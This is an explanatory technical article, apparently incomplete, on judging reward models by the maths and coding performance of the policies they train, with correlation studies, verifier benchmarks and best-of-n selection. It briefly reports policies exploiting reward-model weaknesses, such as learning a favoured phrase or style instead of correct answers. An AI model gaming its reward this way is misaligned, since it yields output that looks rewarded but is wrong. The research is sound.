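# Evaluating reward models by the mathematics and coding performance of the policies they train

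## What a reward model is and how training a policy tests it

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer. Developers use these scores to train language models. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, for which OpenAI trained a reward model on the judgements of human raters (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Because training steers the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, anyone who builds or uses a reward model needs to know how good its scores are. One way to test this is to train a policy with the reward model and then give the policy mathematics and programming problems, whose answers a program can check without using the reward model.

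The proxy reward is the score that training pushes up, here the reward model's output. The oracle score is an independent measure of how good the answer really is, such as whether the final number matches the answer key. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) states the method's premise roughly as follows: training maximises the average proxy reward over prompts and sampled answers, and if the proxy is good, the average true reward should rise with it. Training a policy and scoring it on checkable problems directly tests whether the true reward rises.

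### Fitting scores to preferences

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. For example, the scalar reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) are copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with one added layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number.

The training data are pairs. For each prompt x there are two answers and a label for the better one. The labels may come from people, or from another language model: Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained some of their reward models on about 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o had judged. Nobody has to supply a numerical grade. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, gets from comparisons to numbers by assuming that the probability of one answer beating another depends on their scores r as follows:

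P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the observed labels probable, that is, to minimise the average of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over the dataset, where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the other. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other 1, the model gives the label a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Swap the two scores and the loss is 1.31, so the fit pushes them back round.

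The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself. Training teaches the model that one answer is better than another answer to the same prompt, and both answers can be wrong. This is an awkward starting point for mathematics, where we want to know whether an answer is right.

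The pairwise fit also suggests the standard way to grade a reward model, ranking accuracy, which is the share of examples in a fixed dataset where the reward model scores the better answer above the worse ones. Most of the benchmark by Malik and colleagues pairs one correct answer with three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Measuring ranking accuracy requires no policy and no training, but it tests the reward model only on answers collected beforehand.

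### Other kinds of scorer

Scalar reward models of this sort compete with several other ways of scoring an answer.

| Kind | What it returns | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | One number for the whole answer | Pairs of better and worse answers |
| Outcome reward model | One score for a whole solution, an estimate of whether it is correct | Solutions with a correct or incorrect label |
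| Process reward model | A score for each step of a solution | Labels for individual steps |
| Generative reward model | A written critique, then a score | A language model that someone has prompted or trained to judge |
| Model-based verifier | A verdict on correctness | A language model, usually with a reference answer in view |
| Rule-based checker | A verdict on correctness | A reference answer or a set of tests, and no learning |

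The boundaries between these types are less clear than in the table. In the implementation that Lambert treats as canonical, an outcome reward model predicts at every token whether the solution will end in a correct answer, and the user averages those predictions, or takes the lowest, to get one score. Lambert counts a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as an ordinary scalar reward model, although many people call it an outcome reward model. In a process reward model, the label for a step (commonly +1, 0 or −1) reflects whether the step is sound, not necessarily whether it helps solve the problem. Generative reward models depend heavily on the underlying language model. The one in *HelpSteer3-Preference* worked only after its developers switched to a starting model that reasons before it responds.

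A rule-based checker is the simplest of these. If the problem is to sum all primes below 20 and the policy is told to put its final answer in a box, a one-line program can extract the boxed number and compare it with 77. For a function that should return Fibonacci numbers, the checker runs the code and checks whether the tenth is 55. The reward is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails.

Even these checkers sometimes reward wrong answers (false positives) or reject correct ones (false negatives). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, gives the example of a string-matching checker that treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based checker in the survey had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language-model verifier had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

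### One training step

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows most plainly how scores become changes in a policy. The policy samples a group of G answers to one prompt. A scorer gives each a reward. The algorithm then works out each answer's advantage, meaning how much better it did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / (std(r₁, …, r_G) + ε)

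The ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the policy answers the prime-number question four times and is right once, so the checker returns 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The update then makes every token of the correct answer more likely, with weight 1.73, and every token of the wrong answers less likely, with weight 0.58. A technique called clipping removes the benefit of moving any token's probability past a set limit, which keeps a single batch from changing the policy too much. The cycle then repeats with new prompts, often for thousands of batches.

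(These numbers use the population standard deviation. Dividing by G − 1 instead gives 0.5, and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things on which the estimate depends, and Lambert's sample code calls a PyTorch function whose default is the second version. It is a small matter, unless two runs that are supposed to differ only in their reward model also differ in this.)

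If a learned reward model replaces the checker and scores the four answers 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, the advantages are again 1.73 and −0.58. The formula discards the scale of the rewards, so a tiny difference in score pushes the policy as hard as the difference between right and wrong. When all four answers are wrong, the checker gives them equal rewards, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient. Gupta and Joshi describe this situation as common even with a correct verifier. The reward model will still rank the four wrong answers, and the policy will move towards the top-ranked one. Whether that is progress depends on whether that answer is any closer to a solution, which training a policy can reveal.

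These experiments also often use two other algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network to predict the reward still to come at each token, and compares answers with that prediction instead of a group average. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each answer with the mean reward of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. In the example above, this gives values of 1 and −0.33.

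Any of the three can include a KL penalty, which penalises the policy in proportion to its KL divergence, a measure of how far its outputs have moved from those of a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty helps guard against overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the oracle score stalls or falls. Lambert reports that many recipes for training on mathematics and code with rule-based checkers now omit it. It is less obvious that this is wise with a learned reward model, since the penalty keeps the policy's answers similar to some of those the reward model was trained on.

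### The logic of the test

In a controlled comparison of reward models, researchers train one policy with each, using the same starting policy, training prompts, algorithm and settings. They then give every policy the same problems, none of which appeared in training, and count correct answers. Since only the reward model varies, any difference between the policies beyond noise must come from it.

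Malik and colleagues ran a version of this with 17 reward models. Each run used PPO and started from the same policy, an open model with 8 billion parameters (Tulu 3 8B SFT), with prompts from one fixed collection. They averaged each trained policy's scores over nine tasks, including mathematics and coding. The control was not perfect, because they reported the best checkpoint for each reward model across several hyperparameter settings. That choice is defensible, since it compares the reward models at their best, but it measures how good a policy one can get from a reward model with some tuning. A single fixed recipe might order the reward models differently.

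The usual score is pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over the problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If a policy solves a given problem a quarter of the time, its pass@1 on that problem is 0.25 and its pass@4 is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 0.68. Training with a reward model may make a policy reliably produce correct answers that it used to produce only occasionally, which raises pass@1 but barely changes pass@k for large k.

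Mathematics and code suit the test because the oracle score is easy to compute and does not depend on the reward model. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) instead judged their trained policies by human preference, and needed 12,190 votes from users of a public website over six days. Human voters also respond to length and tone, whereas the final number in a mathematics answer is right or wrong however well the answer is written.

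Shang and colleagues count even these "oracle" checks as imperfect proxies, because a final-answer check usually ignores the intermediate steps and can misread the answer, and because no set of unit tests is complete. Errors that affect every policy alike barely affect a comparison between reward models. It is more worrying if a reward model teaches its policy to write answers in a format the checker cannot parse, since that policy will look worse at mathematics than it is.

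It is also odd to test reward models on mathematics and code, the domains that need them least. Lambert notes that most training setups for checkable mathematics and code don't use a learned reward model.

A checker needs tests or a reference answer, which many programming requests and mathematical questions lack. A proof in ordinary prose, for example, has no final number to compare. Generating the missing tests automatically is risky. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair a test suite were defective and rejected the reference solution. A checker's signal is also sparse. On a hard problem the policy may fail every time and learn nothing, while a reward model that can tell a nearly correct attempt from a hopeless one still gives it a signal to learn from. Many training recipes also mix the two kinds of reward. According to Lambert,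 the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training combined checkable reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. In all these cases a developer wants to know how the reward model behaves as a training signal, and its mistakes are easiest to see on problems with known answers.

### What the test costs

Frick and colleagues call running the full training and measuring the resulting model the "gold-standard approach". They reason that a reward model exists to train policies and that only the trained policy's performance ultimately matters. Full training also tests the reward model on answers that no dataset assembled in advance contains, because the policy keeps changing during reinforcement learning and the reward model has to score answers that the policy has learned to write because of earlier scores.

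The same group also calls the approach "prohibitively expensive", and cost limited its own experiment to nine reward models. The group also replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to a fixed set of preference pairs. The base model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model's top-scoring answer became the preferred one, and a random draw, the same for every reward model, selected the rejected one from the lower-ranked answers. This controls the comparison tightly, but the reward models scored only answers from the untrained policy. The experiment therefore didn't test them on the answers a policy produces as it trains, which is what makes full training so informative. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that an online algorithm such as PPO may cause more overoptimisation or require different qualities in a reward model.

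At the upper end, Lambert describes a reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, that took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or roughly 113,000 GPU-hours. Tests of reward models generally use much smaller policies and shorter runs, but they require a run for each reward model, repeats with new random seeds, and trial runs to find workable settings. Lambert estimates that developing a training recipe takes 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs. Measuring ranking accuracy, by contrast, only requires the reward model to score a few thousand stored answers. Malik and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of more than a hundred reward models and trained policies with 17.

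## What reward model benchmark scores predict about trained policies

Measuring a reward model's ranking accuracy takes far less compute than training a policy with it, so a developer first has to decide whether the training run is needed. If reward models with higher benchmark scores reliably produced better policies, the scores would be enough. Several groups have tested whether they do by scoring a handful of reward models on fixed datasets, training a policy with each, and correlating the scores with the policies' performance.

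Frick and colleagues did so with their nine DPO-trained policies. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used PPO-trained policies. For *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built their own reward models so that they could control the errors. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied generative reward models.

| Study | Reward models | Training | Measure of the policy | Correlation with benchmark score |
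|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 overall; negative for RewardBench |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 | PPO | Mathematics, reasoning, code and safety benchmarks | 0.55; 0.21 for RewardBench |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Gold reward | 0.61; 0.15 on mathematics prompts |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Average of eight benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |

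(Wen and colleagues correlate ranks; the others use Pearson's coefficient. RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, has about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer.)

These samples are very small. With nine independent reward models, a correlation of 0.77 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The nine here come from only six model families, so they may not be fully independent.

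### Predicting human votes

Frick and colleagues wanted to know which low-compute measurement of a reward model best predicts the results of training a policy with it. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. One contains 16,038 pairs of answers with votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. The other contains 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks with checkable answers, including MATH (competition problems) and MBPP-Plus (short Python tasks), with 32 sampled answers to each prompt. They computed 12 metrics in 12 domains across the two parts, then looked for the metrics that tracked how well the trained policies did with voters.

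Plain pairwise accuracy on the human-vote data predicted the outcome best. Metrics that used the reward model's scores to rank whole language models, and then compared that ranking with the human one, had almost no correlation with the outcome. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy did. The correlation was highest, at 0.80, when the researchers summarised each reward model by a low quantile of its category scores. They suggest that a policy can exploit any domain in which its reward model is weak.

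Reward model scores based on Chatbot Arena votes predict the trained policies' ratings, which is unsurprising because those ratings also come from Chatbot Arena votes and most of the training prompts came from the same site. The other half of the benchmark matters more for mathematics and code, and MATH was its best single predictor. In the published scores, a reward model's accuracy on MATH pairs has a correlation of about 0.75 with its policy's rating, against about 0.41 for MBPP-Plus. With only nine policies, the MBPP-Plus correlation is compatible with no relationship. Voters also respond to style, so a policy could be rated highly even if its reward model taught it to write worse code. This may have nearly happened with InternLM2-7B-Reward, which picked the correct program over an incorrect one only 44% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Its policy ranked third of the nine.

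RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings of the trained policies in this experiment. This may be partly because the researchers chose popular reward models that already scored well on RewardBench, which left little spread in the scores and makes prediction harder for any benchmark. Still, developers usually choose among high-scoring reward models too. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy. Four of the nine policies rated slightly below the model they started from, though the differences were within the margin of error.

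### Predicting correct answers

Liu and colleagues came closer to testing mathematics and code directly. They suspected that older benchmarks were too easy because a strong language model had often written the better answer and a weak one the worse, so a reward model could succeed by recognising the strong model's style. In their benchmark, RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both answers to every mathematics and coding prompt, and they used a reference answer or unit tests to determine which was correct. They then had each answer rewritten in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. "Hard accuracy" is how often a reward model prefers the correct answer when the wrong one has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model overall, had a hard accuracy of 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on code, so it usually preferred the wrong answer in these comparisons.

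To see whether this mattered for training, they took four existing reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset of 60,000 examples, and the policies that other researchers had trained with them. The policies' tasks included GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval+ and MBPP+ (Python problems), and tests of general reasoning and safety. RM-Bench scores correlated with the policies' results at 0.55 (p = 0.07), and RewardBench scores at 0.21 (p = 0.51).

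This is weak support for the "strong" correlation claimed in the paper's abstract. The p-values are consistent with a sample of twelve, presumably the four reward models in each of three task groups, and results for the same reward model in different groups are not independent. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but ordinary same-style accuracy for code, reasoning that code usually comes in one style. That choice is reasonable, but with only four reward models it can change the coefficient substantially. The pooled coefficient also doesn't show how well the benchmark predicts mathematics performance alone.

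Wen and colleagues have a figure for mathematics alone, and it is discouraging. They trained ten reward models from the same language model (Llama-3-8B-Instruct), randomly flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Every reward model then took a turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies. For each pairing they calculated

[J(π) − J(π₀)] / [J(π\*) − J(π₀)]

where J is the average gold reward, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy trained on the proxy, and π\* the policy trained directly on the gold reward. A value of 1 means that the proxy was as good to train on as the real thing. A value of 0 means no improvement, and the shortfall from 1 is the policy's regret.

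Accuracy across all RewardBench prompts had a rank correlation of 0.753 with this outcome when the reward model only picked the best of n samples, and 0.610 after PPO. The PPO correlation was 0.527 on coding prompts and 0.145 on mathematics prompts. A reward model's accuracy on safety questions predicted the mathematics result better (0.313) than its accuracy on mathematics did. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during PPO. Another possible explanation is that the gold reward here is also a reward model, so the mathematics result measures how highly that model scores the answers, and its scores may not reflect which answers are right. An experiment that checked answers against a key could give a different result.

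### Why equal scores can lead to different policies

The same study gives a simple model in which accuracy would be all one needs. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and with variances σ_r² and σ². Then only a fraction of any selected gain in proxy reward is real:

d = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

Accuracy a on random pairs depends on the same two variances. Wen and colleagues worked out the relationship numerically, but it has a closed form, d = sin²(π(a − ½)). A reward model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly would keep half of the apparent gain, and one that ranks 90% correctly would keep about nine tenths. By this formula, two reward models with equal accuracy would be equally good to train on.

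Their measurements contain outliers that this curve does not explain. With one gold reward, further selection by the proxies hardly ever lowered the true score, but with another it did so for nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy. The most likely reason is that the curve assumes independent noise. Two reward models that both rank stored answers with 90% accuracy can affect a policy differently. If one makes its errors at random, the policy can learn little from them. If the other's errors all come from overrating answers with a certain opening phrase, the policy can learn the phrase, and soon almost every answer contains it.

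Lai and colleagues found two real reward models that had similar benchmark scores but produced different results in training. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2, and 65.1% and 65.2% on the human votes from Preference Proxy Evaluations. The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The proxy reward climbed steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on the downstream tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

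Accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, a verifier without access to reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. A score measured on the starting policy's answers could therefore be badly out of date by the end of a successful run.

### Verifiers that see the reference answer

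Ranking accuracy is less suitable for a verifier that compares an answer with the answer key, since the verifier classifies single answers as correct or incorrect. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer that human annotators had checked. A harder version, VerifyBench-Hard, contains 1,000 answers on which five strong language models had disagreed. The researchers also used five verifiers as the reward for training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a large set of mathematics problems.

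| Verifier | VerifyBench | Numerical answers only | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% | 65.8% | 33.9% |
| Math-Verify (rule-based) | 67.0% | 85.6% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 83.2% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 95.2% | 72.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 97.4% | 84.3% |

The last two verifiers brought clear gains on three mathematics benchmarks, while weaker ones could leave the policy worse than before training. This is the best evidence that a static score can indicate that a reward will harm the policy. It doesn't establish a minimum acceptable score, because no verifier scored between 81% and 92%, and the acceptable error rate might differ for another policy or set of problems.

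The rule-based checker's ranking also differs between the columns. It scores poorly overall because half of VerifyBench consists of multiple-choice and free-text answers, which it was not built to read. On numerical answers it beats Qwen3-1.7B, and on the hard set it beats even Qwen3-4B. The second column is more useful for someone training on problems with numerical answers, since the overall score ranks the checker too low for that purpose.

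Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) report a similar effect in *xVerify*. They trained small language models to decide whether an answer matches a reference, and on their test set the 7-billion-parameter version was right 97.5% of the time, against 65.9% for Math-Verify. On the mathematics questions, the gap shrinks from 32 points to 10 (96.4% against 86.7%). Most of the overall advantage comes from question types that a mathematics training run would never use, so it is a poor guide to how much a policy would improve if xVerify replaced Math-Verify in training.

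Accuracy can also mislead when most answers are wrong, as they are on hard training problems. VerifyBench-Hard contains 709 wrong answers out of 1,000, so a program that rejected every answer would score 70.9%, nearly as high as Qwen3-4B. A policy trained with that program would never receive a reward. A similar problem appears in the second test set that Chen and colleagues used, where a judge called Auto-J-13B was right about 76.5% of the mathematics answers but had an F1 score of only 9.9%. F1 combines how many correct answers a judge finds with how often its approvals are right. Together, the two numbers imply that Auto-J-13B recognised fewer than one correct answer in ten. Benchmarks therefore need to report false positives and false negatives separately.

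### Checking a judge's reasons

Verdicts predict training results unevenly, and the reasons behind them may predict those results better. A generative reward model can prefer the right answer for a bad reason, such as its bullet points, which Lai and colleagues call spurious correctness. They had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each benchmark pair and then judge whether the reward model's explanation identified the same decisive difference. Their Fidelity Score is the share of pairs for which the reward model gets both the verdict and the reason right. The policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, and by this test RRM-32B had given bad reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

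Across all the reward models tested, verdict accuracy correlated with the average policy score at 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 on the three benchmarks, while the Fidelity Score correlated at 0.95, 0.92 and 0.96. This contrast depends heavily on one reward model, RRM-32B. The published coefficients match a sample of seven, made up of RRM-32B and the six reward models with tabulated results. Among those six, verdict accuracy correlates with the policy average at between 0.65 and 0.81, and the Fidelity Score at between 0.81 and 0.92. Verdict accuracy therefore did fairly well among the six, though the Fidelity Score's check on reasons still helps and is very useful for catching RRM-32B, the one disastrous reward model.

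The advantage disappears for mathematics and code. Lai and colleagues tested their policies on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. All six tabulated policies had a lower average across these three tests than the model they started from, and five of them were within a point of each other. On HelpSteer3, both verdict accuracy and the Fidelity Score correlate with this average at roughly 0.5, mostly because of one weak policy. The large gains were in chat, as might be expected from training prompts that came from Chatbot Arena, so the high coefficients apply to conversational quality.

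Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared judges' reasons with those of human annotators. They broke each human explanation into separate points and counted how many the judge also made. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini gave similarly accurate verdicts, but o3-mini matched the human reasons only about half as well. In one case, both preferred the right advertisement, but o3 checked the character limit while o3-mini praised the emoji.

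The paper's training experiment compares two reward models, one trained to give correct verdicts and the other to give correct verdicts for the right reasons. The policy trained with the second model scored higher on Arena-Hard v2, a chat benchmark, with 69.1% against 62.0% on creative writing and 21.2% against 19.1% on difficult prompts, though the confidence intervals for the difficult prompts overlap. But the second reward model's verdicts were also more accurate on both of the paper's reward model benchmarks (87.1% against 84.9%, and 82.0% against 75.7%). Ranking the two models by verdict accuracy would therefore have given the same order, so the experiment can't show that scoring the reasons as well helps predict policy performance.

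A reward can provide a better training signal without agreeing more closely with human preferences. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a reward that breaks an instruction into a list of requirements and grades the response on each one with a language model and, where possible, a small program. Its scores matched human preferences about as well as those of many fine-tuned reward models, but it gave a stronger learning signal for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The experiments covered instruction following and chat, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for mathematics or coding.

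### Decisions a benchmark score can support

A benchmark score is most useful for rejecting reward models. A reward model that does no better than chance at telling correct programs from incorrect ones is a bad candidate for training a coding policy, whatever its overall average score. The VerifyBench runs suggest the same for a verifier that misjudges a fifth or more of the answers it will grade in training. The score has to come from the domain the policy will be trained on, since InternLM2-7B-Reward would fail on code but pass on MATH, where it was right 73% of the time.

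Benchmark scores can also narrow a long list of reward models if the gaps between scores are large. RM-Bench has 228 coding prompts, so at around 55% accuracy the standard error is up to three points, and several of its leading reward models are separated by less than that on code. Choosing between models on such a small margin is little better than choosing at random. For example, choosing RRM-32B over Qwen3-14B for its 0.6-point lead on two benchmarks would have ruined the policy.

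Developers who build their own screening set can make it more informative by choosing prompts that resemble those on which the policy will be judged. Wen and colleagues found that the correlation with PPO results weakened as they replaced or reworded the test prompts. Pairs of a very good answer and a middling one predicted PPO results better than pairs of a middling answer and a bad one, presumably because a policy in training soon stops producing bad answers. Scoring five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to at most 0.69, but under a fixed annotation budget the extra answers gave no significant advantage for PPO. Sampling the answers from the model to be trained did not consistently help.

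None of the static scores in these studies can be used to predict whether a policy will improve at mathematics or when its training should stop, because both depend on answers the policy has not yet written. A score that predicts results well for one method also does not necessarily do so for another. RewardBench 2 scores, for instance, track best-of-n results closely but predict PPO results much less well. Benchmark scores are enough for discarding weak reward models, but a developer who has to choose between two good ones, or to claim that either improves mathematics or code, needs to train policies with both.

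## Best-of-n selection as a cheaper test

Best-of-n selection takes more compute than scoring stored answers but much less than training a policy. The policy generates many answers to each problem, the reward model scores them, and a checker checks whether the highest-scoring answer is correct. Unlike most benchmarks, this tests the reward model on answers from the policy that the developer intends to train.

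### Running the test

The developer collects problems with known answers and has the policy write N answers to each. Every candidate reward model scores the same answers, and a checker marks each answer right or wrong. The developer then uses the scores and marks to calculate how often each reward model's top choice among n answers would be correct, for each n up to N, and plots that accuracy against n.

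The plot also needs a flat line at the policy's pass@1, which is the expected result of random selection, and a line for pass@n, which is the result of selecting a correct answer whenever the n samples include one. A reward model's result is easiest to interpret as the share of the gap between these lines that it closes.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, ran such a test with a small model, OLMo-2-0425-1B, which generated 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions. Random choice was right 20.9% of the time and perfect choice 77.2%. Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and needs no reward model, scored 45.5%. Hou then randomly flipped some of an accurate checker's verdicts. With 10% flipped, best-of-32 accuracy was 53.1%, or 57% of the possible gain over random choice. With 30% flipped, it was 28.7%, well below majority voting. A checker based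 only on answer format scored 21.3%, about the same as random choice.

Every reward model scored the same 16,384 answers. By contrast, one of Hou's 80-step training runs generated 20,480 answers to test a single reward, and also had to update the policy. Sharing the answers also makes the comparison fairer, because an unlucky sample affects every reward model.

### Estimating accuracy at every n

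The obvious way to estimate best-of-2 accuracy is to draw two answers, see which one the reward model prefers, and repeat. This wastes most of the data. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that browses the web to answer questions, gives an unbiased estimator that uses every possible group of n answers. For each problem, sort the N answers by reward, lowest first, and let cᵢ be 1 if the i-th answer is correct and 0 if not. Then

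accuracy at n = Σᵢ [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] × cᵢ, for i from n to N

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The i-th answer wins a group only if the other n − 1 members come from the i − 1 answers ranked below it. The weight is therefore the share of all groups that the i-th answer wins. Averaging the result over problems gives one point on the curve.

Suppose N = 4, n = 2, and the answers, sorted from lowest to highest reward, have correctness 0, 1, 0, 1. They rank highest in 0, 1, 2 and 3 of the C(4, 2) = 6 possible pairs, so their weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The estimate is 1/6 + 3/6 = 0.667, against a base rate of 0.5. A perfect ranking would put both correct answers on top and score 5/6, or 0.833, so this reward model achieves half of the possible gain.

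When n equals N, the top answer gets all the weight and each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1. The estimate is much steadier if N is several times the largest n of interest. The handling of ties also matters, especially with scorers that return only 0 or 1. If the code happens to sort correct answers above incorrect ones with the same score, the estimate will be too high. Giving each tied answer the average weight of the tied positions avoids this and has the same effect as breaking ties at random.

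### How far selection moves the policy

Choosing the best of n answers changes the distribution of outputs, much as training does. The standard formula for its KL divergence from the original policy is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. The formula gives 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 4.55 for n = 256. Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.7 nats, so moving further from the starting policy soon becomes expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, went up to n = 60,000 and reached only about 10 nats.

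Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. At most, selection can always return the better answer, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples are drawn. The formula gives 4.55 nats for n = 256 and keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when the policy is unlikely to write the same answer twice among the n samples and the reward model gives every answer a different score.

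Long mathematical solutions rarely repeat word for word, so the formula for best-of-n divergence is usually accurate with a scalar reward model. It can overstate the divergence with a checker that returns only 0 or 1, because selection can at most restrict the policy to approved answers. If the checker approves a quarter of the policy's answers, the divergence cannot exceed log 4, or 1.39 nats, however large n is.

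### Reading the curves

The largest published best-of-n comparison is in the RewardBench 2 paper. Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven evaluations, including GSM8K, MATH and the programming test HumanEval+. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the best answer to each prompt. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their average best-of-16 results. Accuracy on the benchmark's factuality questions was the best predictor of overall results, while accuracy on its mathematics questions was an especially strong predictor for GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+. The link to HumanEval+ is useful because RewardBench 2 has no coding section.

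The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. They also tried stronger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5-7B Instruct, but too many of these policies' 16 answers were correct, and the results on different tasks stopped correlating with each other. A reward model's skill is hard to measure when nearly any choice would be right or when the policy almost never succeeds. The gap between the lines for random and perfect choice shows whether a set of problems suits the policy, before anyone runs a reward model.

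Sampling more answers does not always improve accuracy. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K and an early outcome reward model for it. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, labelled the solutions by their final answers, and trained a second model to predict the labels. With models of 6 billion parameters, test accuracy rose as the reward model chose from up to 400 answers per problem, and fell beyond that. By the formula above, 400 answers correspond to about 5 nats.

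Drawing more samples gives more chances to find a correct solution, but Cobbe and colleagues suggest that it also raises the chance of finding a wrong one that the reward model scores even higher. Choosing the final answer by a vote among several of the top-ranked solutions helped. The best number of solutions to include was three to five with 100 samples, and about 30 with 3,200. They also found that a large policy with a small reward model did much better than the reverse, and took this as a sign that the reward model may often rely on coarse heuristics.

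Newer scorers can also stop benefiting from more answers. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge chose a correct answer on 53.0% of MATH-500 problems when given 32 answers, 50.4% when given 64 and 51.0% when given 128. With 500 problems, those differences are small enough to be noise, but quadrupling the number of answers brought no visible benefit. *SWE-World* (2026) compares three scorers on the same attempts at repairing real software. One raised the success rate from 55.0% with a single attempt to 68.2% with eight, improving at every step. The other two reached only about 59.5%, and one of them had levelled off by around five attempts.

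The full curve of accuracy against n is more useful than a single point. If the curve levels off far below perfect selection, the reward model cannot separate the highest-scoring wrong answers from the right ones. If it falls as n grows, the reward model scores some kind of wrong answer above right ones, which is a bad sign for training.

### Why success may not carry over to training

Only a reward model's accuracy in ranking answers matters for best-of-n selection. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is optimal for best-of-n, because the answer it gives the highest reward is also the best of the n.

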